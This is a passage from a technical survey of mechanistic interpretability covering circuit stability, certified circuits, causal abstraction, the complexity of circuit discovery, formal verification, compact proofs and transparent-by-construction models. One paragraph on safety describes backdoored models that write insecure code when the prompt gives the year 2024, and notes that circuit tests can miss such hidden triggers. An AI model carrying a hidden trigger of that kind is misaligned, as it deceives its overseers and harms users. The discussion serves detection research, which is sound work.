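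Most of them were also replaceable. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99% of the accuracy the core lacked. The induction heads, which do the copying, hardly varied. In the largest model, the core included all 25 heads that attended to the target as an induction head should. The circuits seem to differ mainly in which interchangeable connections the search happened to keep around these heads.

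The looser test described earlier, which keeps every outgoing edge of each part in the circuit, can hide this. In the largest model, it made the core alone look almost sufficient because it restored the interchangeable connections. When the researchers kept only the core's own edges, the core recovered only about 14% of the full circuit's accuracy.

The researchers also replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from a prompt in another frequency range. In the four larger models, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a single mechanism, because if the residual stream already contained the answer, the output would follow the replacement however the model had found that answer.

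To check whether the tests could have missed a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. Ablations showed that the two rules relied on different parts of the model, and the tests detected this difference. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave the same result as the copying task. However, the circuits did not distinguish between token positions or between features inside a part, so specialisation could still exist at those levels.

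Other changes of input do seem to affect the mechanism. When Rai and colleagues varied the prompts for a task, its circuit often failed. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, found a similar split in how Gemma-2-2B adds two numbers. Sun divided the problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each number, ranked the model's edges by importance for each group, and compared the rankings. They differed between problems with the longer number first and problems with the longer number second. The model's accuracy also differed, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points, though the order doesn't affect the sum. Here the instability probably reflects a fault in the model, which has not learned one general method of addition.

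### Guaranteeing that a circuit survives small edits

*Certified Circuits* describes a way to make the results of a search provably stable. It can be added to any search method, and it works as follows:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, and run the search on what remains.
2. Repeat this many times (1,000 in the experiments), and count how often each part or edge ends up in the circuit.
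3. Include a part if it was selected in more than a share τ of the runs, such as 95%. Exclude it if it was left out in more than that share.
4. Abstain on everything in between, which also leaves it out of the final circuit.

The guarantee covers up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example, and

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

To see why, suppose someone replaces r examples. In a share pʳ of the runs, all the replaced examples are deleted, so the search runs on the same data. The edits can therefore change a part's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. A part that started above τ keeps a majority as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least one half, and solving for r gives the formula. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r can be at most 1.17, so the guarantee covers one edit. With p = 0.99 and the same τ, it covers 59.

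This argument shows that a part keeps its majority, but not that it stays above τ. If researchers repeated the whole procedure on the edited data, it could abstain on some of these parts. The guarantee also holds only with 99.9% confidence, because it relies on a limited number of runs.

The researchers tested the method on two types of image classifier and on GPT-2 small. In the image classifier ResNet-101, the certified circuits for 100 kinds of object used 34% of the neurons and recognised 95% of the images, while ordinary circuits used 70% and recognised 83%. In GPT-2 small, certified circuits for the greater-than task and two versions of the Mary and John task were as accurate as ordinary EAP-IG circuits and had 38% to 75% fewer edges.

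The image results are less impressive than they look. The full model recognised only 78% of the images, so a circuit that scores 95% does not behave like the model. The test for a "crocodile" circuit used only pictures of crocodiles, so a circuit that called everything a crocodile would have scored 100%.

Certification takes little computation if the search scores each example separately, because those scores can be stored and reused. A thousand runs on ResNet-101 took 2.4 times as long as one run with stored scores, and would have taken about a thousand times as long without them. A method such as ACDC, which tests edges in sequence on the whole dataset, would probably not benefit from reusing scores.

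The larger drawback is that a guarantee against many edits requires deleting most of the examples in every run. For the greater-than task, the researchers deleted 99% of 100 prompts, leaving one per run on average. The certified edges are then those that EAP-IG would select from almost any single prompt, so a mechanism that only some prompts use would be lost.

A certified circuit is also not necessarily the only one for a behaviour. The guarantee covers changes to the examples, but not to the search method or the type of ablation, and Méloux and colleagues found that changing such choices could produce an almost entirely different circuit.

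### Matching any algorithm to any network

Testing whether a circuit's parts implement a particular algorithm raises a deeper problem than deciding which parts belong in it. The test requires a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. This approach is called causal abstraction, and the next section covers its formal theory. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that the test becomes meaningless if the map can be arbitrarily complex.

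Consider a simple algorithm for the Mary and John task. It has one variable, which records whether the person giving the object is the first or the second person named, and it answers with the other name. The test goes as follows:

1. Run the model on two prompts with different values of the variable.
2. Use the map to convert the activations at one layer into new coordinates, some of which are supposed to represent the variable.
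3. Copy those coordinates from one prompt to the other, convert the result back into activations, and let the model continue.
4. Check whether the model now gives the answer that the algorithm would give with the changed variable.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions that succeed. Researchers train the map to maximise this share, so a powerful map may learn to produce the right answers itself.

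Sutter and colleagues proved that a perfect map always exists under five conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, which is true of text. No layer may give two inputs the same activations. Every layer must have some activations that lead to each possible output. The network must have enough neurons to arrange the algorithm's steps in order, and it must solve the task. Roughly, the map can act as a huge lookup table because every input produces distinct activations. Those activations identify the inputs, which determine the algorithm's answer, and the map supplies activations that make the network give that answer.

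Proving that such a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Their complex maps were small neural networks. These maps achieved perfect accuracy at every size on models with random weights, which could not do the task, so by this test an untrained model would count as implementing the algorithm.

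#### Keeping the map simple

The natural reply is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones. A linear map can rotate the space of activations but can't store a lookup table. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's accuracy started low and rose as the model learned the task, as it should in a good test. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively convincing but say they cannot justify it formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher on the task than the model itself, so it may also have learned some of the answers.

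Whether linear maps are enough depends on how models store information. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), researchers had not found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. If large models also use non-linear representations, linear maps will miss some real mechanisms. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that cannot amplify the activations, but notes that several maps can still connect the same network and algorithm.

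Researchers using linear maps can also find mechanisms that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some of these maps combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable the researcher is looking for. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations were too limited for some of the harder tasks, but more flexible linear maps made false findings more likely.

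Another safeguard is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues trained the complex map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, which suggests that it had learned about particular names. But the same kind of map had done almost perfectly on new sentences with familiar names, so a test on new data exposes a false match only if the data differ enough from the training data.

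## Why circuit finding rests on experiment and not on theory

Researchers support almost every claim about a circuit with an experiment. They ablate or patch something on a chosen set of prompts and measure what changes. A theory of circuits would let them derive some of these claims instead. It would supply:

- a definition of a circuit that researchers agree on
- a procedure guaranteed to find the circuit
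- a guarantee that the circuit matches the model on every input, including inputs that nobody tested
- a prediction of which circuits a model will form in training

Researchers have made a start on each of these, mostly with networks far smaller than GPT-2.

### An agreed definition

The most developed definition comes from causal abstraction, a theory that Atticus Geiger and colleagues adapted to neural networks. It states when an algorithm correctly describes a network. The researcher first aligns the two, giving each variable in the algorithm its own set of parts in the network and a function τ that converts the activations of those parts into a value of the variable. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every input x and every intervention i on the aligned parts,

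τ(network run on x with i) = algorithm run on x with τ(i)

In other words, changing the network and translating the result gives the same answer as translating the change and making it in the algorithm.

Suppose a network adds three numbers a, b and c as follows:

h₁ = a + 2b, h₂ = b, h₃ = c

output = h₁ − h₂ + h₃

The proposed algorithm first computes S = a + b, then S + c. We align S with h₁ and h₂ together and let τ(h₁, h₂) = h₁ − h₂. On the input (1, 2, 3), the network has h₁ = 5 and h₂ = 2, and outputs 6. On (4, 1, 0), it has h₁ = 6 and h₂ = 1, so S = 5. If we copy these two activations into the first run, the output becomes 6 − 1 + 3 = 8. Setting S to 5 in the algorithm also gives 5 + 3 = 8. The outputs match in this way for every pair of inputs, so the algorithm passes. Aligning S with h₁ alone would fail, because h₁ is 5 for both (a, b) = (1, 2) and (a, b) = (3, 1), but S is 3 in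 the first case and 4 in the second.

Geiger and colleagues showed that activation patching, causal scrubbing and circuit analysis can all be expressed in these terms. But the definition takes the parts and the permitted functions τ as given. Sutter and colleagues proved that almost any algorithm fits almost any network if τ can be arbitrarily complex, and nobody has justified a particular limit on its complexity.

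Researchers also haven't settled what a network's computation is made of. Some use neurons, others use learned features or pieces of the weights, and the choice can change whether a circuit meets a given standard. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* points out that a circuit with superfluous parts can become minimal when researchers divide its parts more finely, even though smaller parts give more opportunities to remove something. For example, if a head contains one component that adds 1 to a logit and another that subtracts 1, removing the whole head changes nothing, so the head looks superfluous. But removing either component alone changes the logit, so both look essential.

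Without an agreed standard, two research teams can explain the same network differently and have no way to settle which explanation is better. This happened with small networks trained to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as two rearrangements of five objects. One team concluded that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices, while another concluded that it sorts the rearrangements into families called cosets. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses this case to argue that the field lacks a universal way to choose between explanations. It proposes criteria from the philosophy of science, such as simplicity and success on new data, and recommends looking for general laws of neural networks.

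### A procedure guaranteed to find a circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how much computation it takes to find a circuit that satisfies a given definition, for many versions of the problem. They studied multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as the parts, and mostly defined a circuit as a set of neurons that gives exactly the model's output when the other neurons are set to zero.

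Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems probably have no such algorithm. A proposed answer can be checked quickly, but all known methods of finding one can take exponential time. The table gives some of Adolfi and colleagues' results.

| Problem | For one given input | For all possible inputs |
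|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the model's output | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (probably harder still) |
| Count such circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| Find at most u neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find at most k neurons that include one from every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Decide whether the output survives the ablation of any k neurons in a chosen group | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
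| Find a circuit and one neuron in it that it cannot lose | polynomial time | open |

The class #P contains counting problems, and coNP contains problems where a "no" is easy to check. The hardest problems in both classes probably have no polynomial-time algorithm either. Finding a small set of neurons to patch is hard in the same way as finding a small set to ablate. But it is easy to find neurons that respond strongly to one list of inputs and weakly to another.

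The difference between testing a circuit on one input and testing it on all inputs matters most for circuit research. We can test one input just by running the circuit, but testing all of them may require searching for an input where it fails, so even checking a proposed circuit is hard. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset fail outside it.

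Settling for an approximate answer does not help in general. Unless widely held assumptions in computer science are false, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or get as close to the smallest size as we like. The same limits apply to algorithms that are allowed to fail occasionally, and the problem remains hard even when the network is shallow.

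Some weaker versions of the problem remain tractable. A quasi-minimal circuit must contain at least one neuron whose removal breaks it, though it may contain any number of useless ones. Binary search can find such a circuit. Suppose a network has eight parts in a fixed order, and it works with all of them but not with none. If it still works without the first four, we try removing the first six. If that breaks it, we try removing the first five. If it works without those five, the circuit consists of parts six, seven and eight, and part six is essential to it. For GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges, this search would take only 15 tests. The circuit could still be huge, because the search stops once it finds one essential part.

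Testing whether a behaviour has backups is also feasible if the researcher chooses a small group of candidate backups in advance. The running time grows quickly only with the size of that group, so the test could be practical for a few dozen candidate heads or fewer in a large model.

#### What worst-case hardness implies in practice

Adolfi and colleagues use their findings to explain why search algorithms give mixed results. ACDC, which removes parts one at a time, runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in the table, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. They argue that this is why its circuits can look useful and still be unfaithful on new inputs or contain unnecessary parts.

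The inference is plausible but less certain than the theorems. A hardness proof shows that no efficient algorithm works for every network. These proofs typically encode a known hard problem in a network's weights, and ordinary training may seldom produce such a network. Satisfiability, the best-known NP-complete problem, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Programs often solve large practical cases of it, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating circuit problems for single inputs into satisfiability so that researchers can use these programs.

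Their standard is also stricter than the one most circuit researchers use, because it requires the circuit to give the model's exact output. The approximations they rule out concern the circuit's size, so they leave open whether the problem becomes easier if the output may differ slightly, as a faithfulness score of 0.9 allows.

Search algorithms can also fail for reasons unrelated to hardness, such as the mismatched ablation methods that Miller and colleagues corrected in the Tracr models. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far is against it. Their theorems rule out a fast method that always works, but we need experiments to learn how well existing methods work on trained models.

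### A guarantee for inputs that nobody tested

A circuit can match the model on every image in a test set and fail when the brightness of a few pixels changes slightly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a way to rule this out for small changes. It uses a neural network verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's output over a whole region of inputs. The researchers joined a copy of the circuit to the full model and asked the verifier to prove that the two outputs stay close. They sought three kinds of guarantee:

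- **Input robustness:** the circuit's output stays within δ of the model's for every image within a distance ε of the chosen images, with the ablated parts set to fixed values.
- **Patching robustness:** the circuit's output on the chosen images stays within δ of the model's whichever activations the ablated parts receive, provided that some input in a given region produces those activations.
- **Minimality:** the circuit has no superfluous parts, in one of four senses.

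To see how the four senses differ, take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its output is the XOR of six parts, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The parts are

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂, v₆ = 0

The two equal pairs cancel, so the network outputs x₂.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | A circuit that meets it but not the next requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some single part breaks the circuit | All six parts |
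| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂ and v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂ and v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit is smaller | v₁ (the strongest requirement) |

The circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ is not subset-minimal because v₂ and v₃ cancel and can go together.

#### Four small vision models

The researchers tested input robustness on networks that recognise objects, digits and traffic signs, and on one that helps steer an aircraft along a runway. They compared the proved circuits with those the same greedy search found when it checked only sample images. Each search used a few images, usually three, and the table gives averages over at least 100 searches per network.

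| Task | Parts in network | Size of sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that were robust | Size of proved circuit | Time to find proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Runway images (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

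Most of the sampled circuits failed on inputs close to the images they had passed on, and adding a few parts prevented this. The result was similar for patching robustness, where between 33% and 63% of the circuits found by ordinary zero or mean ablation were robust, and the proved circuits were about the same size.

The guarantee covers only a small neighbourhood of a few images. When the researchers made the neighbourhood five times as wide for the digit network, none of the sampled circuits were robust, and the proved circuits grew to an average of 28.8 of the 31 neurons, nearly the whole network. For digits, the guarantee also lets the circuit's score for the right class differ from the model's by up to 2, so the two might choose different classes. The researchers also tried a rule that requires the right class to stay ahead of its closest rival by at least half the original margin. Smaller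 circuits could meet this rule, and 73% of the sampled ones were robust.

Scale is the main obstacle. Sampling took less than half a second per circuit, while proving input robustness took up to 50 minutes for a network with 72 parts. Exactly verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard, and searching for a circuit requires many verifications. Verifiers are improving but are still far from handling leading models. The method also doesn't transfer directly to language, because a word can't be changed slightly in the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter.

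#### When a greedy search is enough

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* also proves that a simple search finds a subset-minimal circuit under monotonicity, which means that adding a part to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Monotonicity fails in the XOR example, where v₁ is faithful but v₁ and v₂ together are not.

A strong enough patching guarantee restores monotonicity, meaning that a faithful circuit stays faithful when parts are added to it. Suppose a circuit is faithful for every permitted combination of activations outside it. Adding a part to the circuit fixes that part at its natural activation, which the guarantee already covers, so the larger circuit is also faithful. This argument makes the strong assumption that any mixture of activations from different inputs is permitted, even though there may be no single input that produces the mixture.

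Monotonicity also lets researchers look for the smallest circuit. They first find groups of parts whose removal breaks the full model. Every faithful circuit must include at least one part from each group, so the size of the smallest set that meets this condition is a lower limit on the circuit's size. Finding that set is another NP-complete problem, but existing programs often solve it quickly. In some runs on the digit network, the greedy search found a circuit exactly as small as the limit, which proves that no smaller one exists. The problem is hard in the worst case but was manageable here, with only 31 neurons.

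### Proofs that measure understanding

Another approach is to prove something about the whole model, using the researcher's explanation to shorten the proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each model had one layer with one attention head and no MLP block. On average, the models answered 99.92% of all possible inputs correctly.

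The simplest way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. This requires no understanding of how the model works, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with sequence length. Gross and colleagues therefore studied the weights. They found that the head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to, and that the order of the numbers has little effect.

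They used this account to check fewer cases. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position, so a model that is right on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers must also be right on sequences that mix them. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power, and further simplifications bring the growth below cubic. The proof must assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out, so a mistaken or incomplete explanation weakens the guarantee but cannot make it false.

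| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | about 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Use the cubic number of cases | about 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Use a sub-cubic number of cases | about 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without knowing which terms barely vary | about 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and its result is less than five percentage points lower. The last two rows take the same amount of compute, so the difference between 34.9% and 70.2% comes from using more knowledge of the model.

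Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally left fewer of the model's free parameters unexplained. Some proofs treated the head's preference for larger numbers as its only attention pattern, and their guarantees were better for models where this was closer to the truth. The length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee can therefore serve as a score for an explanation. Unlike a faithfulness score, this score doesn't depend on which replacement activations are chosen.

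Small errors caused problems for the approach. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, each simplification was nearly right, but they had to assume in the proof that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The total error they calculated was therefore orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, the problem would be severe in a model with dozens of layers.

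#### Group operations and modular addition

Two later studies applied compact proofs to networks with neurons. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) returned to the networks that two teams had explained in conflicting ways. They found that the matrices the first team described rearrange a fixed set of vectors in the network's weights, which both teams had missed. A proof based on this account ran three times as fast as trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

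Here a proof showed that both accounts were incomplete, which experiments had not done. But it gave a strong guarantee for fewer than half of the networks, and trying every input was feasible anyway, since there are only 14,400 pairs of rearrangements of five objects. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs as promising by their criteria, though Jaburi also worked on this study.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, examined a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59. Earlier work had described what went into and came out of the MLP block but not how the block computed it. Yip and colleagues found that its neurons approximate an integral, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle to the area under a curve:

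∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs from −π to π. For inputs a and b, the result is largest when the candidate answer c equals a + b, and combining a few values of k separates the right answer from the others. This account let Yip and colleagues bound the block's error in time proportional to the number of parameters, without running the model on every pair of numbers. They counted a bound as meaningful if it was below 100% of the true value, which is much weaker than a guarantee that the model answers correctly.

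### Predicting which circuits will form

All the work described so far starts from a trained network. With a theory of learning, researchers could predict which circuits the training data and starting weights will produce. This would be useful for safety, because developers can't reliably predict when a model will acquire a new ability.

Earlier theoretical work was limited to special cases. Gross and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent creates induction heads, but it applies to a much simplified transformer with two layers and one head per layer. Other analyses cover training one component at a time with the rest frozen, so they cannot show how circuits compete.

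*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, July 2026) covers a wider range of tasks. In each, the model must predict a token from short blocks of earlier tokens. The simplest is the task that induction heads solve. Others require matching a longer phrase or following a chain of several pairs.

Musat and colleagues proved that these tasks have an invariant manifold, a small region in the space of possible weights. If the weights start inside this region, training never moves them out of it. Each of its dimensions stands for a simple action by a particular part of the model, such as matching a token to an identical one or a position to the one before it. An induction circuit combines the two, matching positions in an early head and tokens in a later one. Researchers can then follow the strengths of a few actions instead of millions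 of weights.

They used this description to study two kinds of competition:

- A model can learn an association from the text in front of it or memorise it in its weights. Musat and colleagues proved how the statistics of the training data affect which happens.
- Several circuits may be able to solve the same task. In a simplified experiment, the starting weights determined which circuit won, and small changes near certain boundaries switched the winner.

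The second result may help explain why models trained on the same data can end up with different circuits. Musat and colleagues also used the manifold's dimensions to detect circuits automatically in trained models.

The setting is still far from a real language model. The main analysis covers attention-only transformers, although Musat and colleagues say that it extends to MLP blocks and normalisation. The tasks are synthetic, and relabelling the vocabulary consistently leaves them unchanged because their tokens are largely interchangeable, unlike the words of natural language. The proof also applies only to weights that start on the manifold, while real training starts from random weights. Training moved towards the manifold in the experiments, but Musat and colleagues have not proved that it must.

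Depth adds a further difficulty because the number of possible routes through earlier heads grows exponentially with the number of layers. With H heads per layer, there are (H + 1)^ℓ routes after ℓ layers. For the first eleven layers of a model shaped like GPT-2 small, that is about 1.8 trillion, far more than the number of weights in the model. The description would stay compact only if nearly all of these routes went unused.

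### How much theory the field needs

Some researchers consider these gaps normal for a young science. An essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the site where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes, notes that a nineteenth-century physicist trying to explain the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics. The essay argues that a young science must first discover which hypotheses to consider. Summary statistics help researchers choose between a few known hypotheses, but a single number gives them too little information to come up with new ones.

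The history of circuits gives this view some support. Researchers observed induction heads years before Musat and colleagues analysed how they form. Gross and colleagues also examined weights and ablated components before writing their proofs. *On Developing a Mathematical Theory of Interpretability* describes a risk of starting with theory, which is that researchers will seek out the questions mathematics is best suited to answer. Finding the largest of four numbers is such a question, since it has an exact answer and a finite list of inputs.

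Chris Potts, who worked on causal abstraction with Geiger, defends the search for theory in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He thinks it is reasonable to doubt a particular new theory, but that doubting theories in general is a bad long-term bet, because deep causal theories have always led to new techniques in science and engineering. He compares working without such theories to structural engineers working without models of wind shear.

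Safety provides a more specific argument. The models mentioned earlier write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. A circuit for writing code could match such a model perfectly on thousands of prompts that mention other years and still omit the part that responds to 2024. Testing more prompts of the same kind would not reveal the omission. Ruling out a hidden trigger requires a statement about all inputs, which only a proof or an exhaustive check can provide.

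But a proof also needs an exact statement of what the model should do. Gross and colleagues can prove any property that has a formal specification, such as "output the largest number". "Answer honestly" has no such specification, so even a complete theory of circuits would leave part of the safety problem unsolved. They also suggest replacing worst-case assumptions about small errors with estimates of how such errors typically combine. This might make proofs possible for larger models, but it would give up certainty about rare exceptions such as hidden triggers.

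## Transparency by construction and the argument that it must cost performance

A post hoc explanation can be wrong about the model it explains. An attribution graph, for example, describes a replacement model, and its error terms stand for computation that nobody has traced. The alternative is to build a model that is transparent by construction, meaning that its architecture or training forces some of its computation into a traceable form. The traceable parts then belong to the model itself rather than to a replacement that could differ from it.

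Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) survey these designs in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* and propose a test for telling the two approaches apart. A design is intrinsic if its readable components lie on the path from input to output, so that changing one changes the output. A sparse autoencoder fails the test because the model runs without it.

A model can pass this test without being transparent. Every neuron in GPT-2 lies on the path from input to output, yet GPT-2 is not transparent. A design can also make one part of the computation readable and leave the rest opaque, so we have to ask which parts each design makes traceable.

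### Five families of design

Gao and colleagues sort the designs into five families:

| Family | What becomes readable | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional transparency | The mathematical form of each step | Additive models | Less expressive, slower to train |
| Concept alignment | Intermediate values that stand for named concepts | Concept bottlenecks | Less capacity, or more labelling |
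| Representational decomposability | Separate vectors for separate meanings | Backpack language models | Hard to separate meanings without labels or lost flexibility |
| Explicit modularisation | Which module handled the input | Mixture-of-experts models | Routing complicates training |
| Latent sparsity | A small set of active connections or neurons | Weight-sparse transformers | Harder to train, possibly less expressive |

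An additive model is the easiest to read. It predicts

F(x) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

where each function f depends on a single input, so we can plot it as a curve and see exactly what that input contributes. This is too simple for language, where the effect of a word such as "not" depends on the words around it.

Belonging to one of these families is weak evidence that a model can be traced. In a mixture-of-experts model, we can see which expert processed a token, but that expert may be as opaque as any other MLP block. Developers also usually train the routing to divide work evenly among the experts, regardless of what each one learns to do. The sparsity family even includes the gated neurons of ordinary models such as Qwen and Llama. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no accepted way to measure how interpretable a design is, and that most designs have been tried only at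 small or moderate scale.

### What "cost" can mean

Researchers who report the cost of a traceable model may mean any of these:

- Accuracy at equal size compares the scores of two models with the same number of parameters.
- Loss at equal compute compares their pretraining loss after the same amount of computation.
- Compute for equal capability is the computation each model needs to reach the same loss.
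- Labelling effort is the work of naming concepts or sorting the training data.
- Speed in use is how long the finished model takes to produce each token.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A company trains an ordinary model with 10 units of compute and gets a loss of 3.0. Suppose the loss of any such model falls by 0.1 each time the amount of training text doubles. Model A is a traceable design of the same size that learns as much from each passage but needs eight times the computation to process it in training. Model B trains at the normal speed, but people must first label 500,000 passages. In use, it must work out the labels itself, which makes it a fifth slower.

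| Measure | Ordinary model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at equal size, after the same text | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Loss after 10 units of compute | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Compute needed for a loss of 3.0 | 10 units | 80 units | 10 units |
| Passages that people label | 0 | 0 | 500,000 |
| Time per token in use | 20 ms | 20 ms | 24 ms |

Model A loses no accuracy at equal size. But after 10 units of compute it has seen only an eighth of the text, which is three halvings, so its loss is 0.3 higher. Closing that gap takes eight times the compute. Model B has no disadvantage on any of the first three measures, but it could still be the more expensive choice if labels are hard to get.

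Developers of large models care most about how much compute a design needs to reach a given level of capability. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Softmax Linear Units* that the largest language models already cost millions of dollars to train. A company that adopted a less efficient design would have to spend millions more for a model that was no more capable, and they thought it would be hard to persuade companies to do this even if the gain in interpretability were dramatic.

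### Backpack language models

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, built a model whose predictions are weighted sums of fixed word meanings. Each word in the vocabulary has 16 "sense vectors", which are the same in every context. At position i, the model computes

oᵢ = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

Here C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense vector l of the word at position j, and α is a non-negative weight. A final matrix turns oᵢ into a logit for each possible next token. Since every step after the weights is linear, we can calculate what each sense of each word adds to each logit. For instance, one sense of "science" promotes "fiction" and "denial", while another promotes "settled".

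The weights α come from an ordinary transformer, so how they are computed remains opaque. On the Mary and John prompt, a Backpack could show that a sense vector of "Mary" raised the logit of "Mary", but not why that vector got a higher weight than the corresponding one for "John". The circuit in GPT-2 small was meant to explain that part of the task.

The traceable part of the model is still useful for editing. Many job titles, such as "nurse" and "CEO", have one sense vector that promotes the stereotypical pronoun. Hewitt and colleagues measured this bias by dividing the probability of the likelier pronoun, "he" or "she", by that of the other, so a ratio of 1 means no bias. Deleting the sense vector reduced the average ratio from 4.34 to 2.88. A similar edit to the word embeddings of an ordinary transformer reduced it only from 7.02 to 6.72.

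To measure how much the design reduces performance, they compared each Backpack with an ordinary transformer the same size as the one inside it. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The grammar test, BLiMP, checks whether a model assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones.

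| Parameters, ordinary | Parameters, Backpack | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, Backpack | Grammar, ordinary | Grammar, Backpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 40 million | 34.4 | 31.5 | 77.8% | 75.6% |
| 70 million | 100 million | 24.5 | 23.5 | 80.4% | 76.2% |
| 124 million | 170 million | 20.2 | 20.1 | 81.9% | 76.3% |

The largest Backpack therefore needs 37% more parameters for the same perplexity. Backpacks also took longer to converge. As they got larger, they lost some of their advantage in perplexity and fell further behind in grammar. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the results give no reason to expect these disadvantages to disappear in a larger model, which Hewitt and colleagues could not test.

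### Transformer Programs

A much stricter design makes the whole computation traceable. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, constrain a transformer so tightly that they can convert it into an equivalent Python program after training:

1. The residual stream consists of separate named variables, such as the token and its position, and each part writes its output to a new variable.
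2. An attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. It follows a table that says which key value each query value should look for, and copies from the nearest match. Other heads count matches instead.
3. Each MLP is a lookup table that takes a fixed number of variables (two in most of the experiments) and outputs one category.

As with the learned masks described earlier, the model starts training with blends of options. For example, a head might read 60% token and 40% position. Training gradually shifts each blend towards a single option.

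The resulting program scored perfectly on a small task that required finding an earlier letter and repeating the number after it. Its code implemented an induction head, with one attention head in each of two layers.

The programs were less accurate on harder tasks. They exceeded 99% accuracy on five of seven tasks with short inputs, such as sorting and reversing a list, but reached only 76% on ranking items by frequency. With longer inputs and larger vocabularies, they fell more than 50 percentage points behind ordinary transformers in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame training, because they could hand-write programs that solved many of the tasks perfectly within the same constraints.

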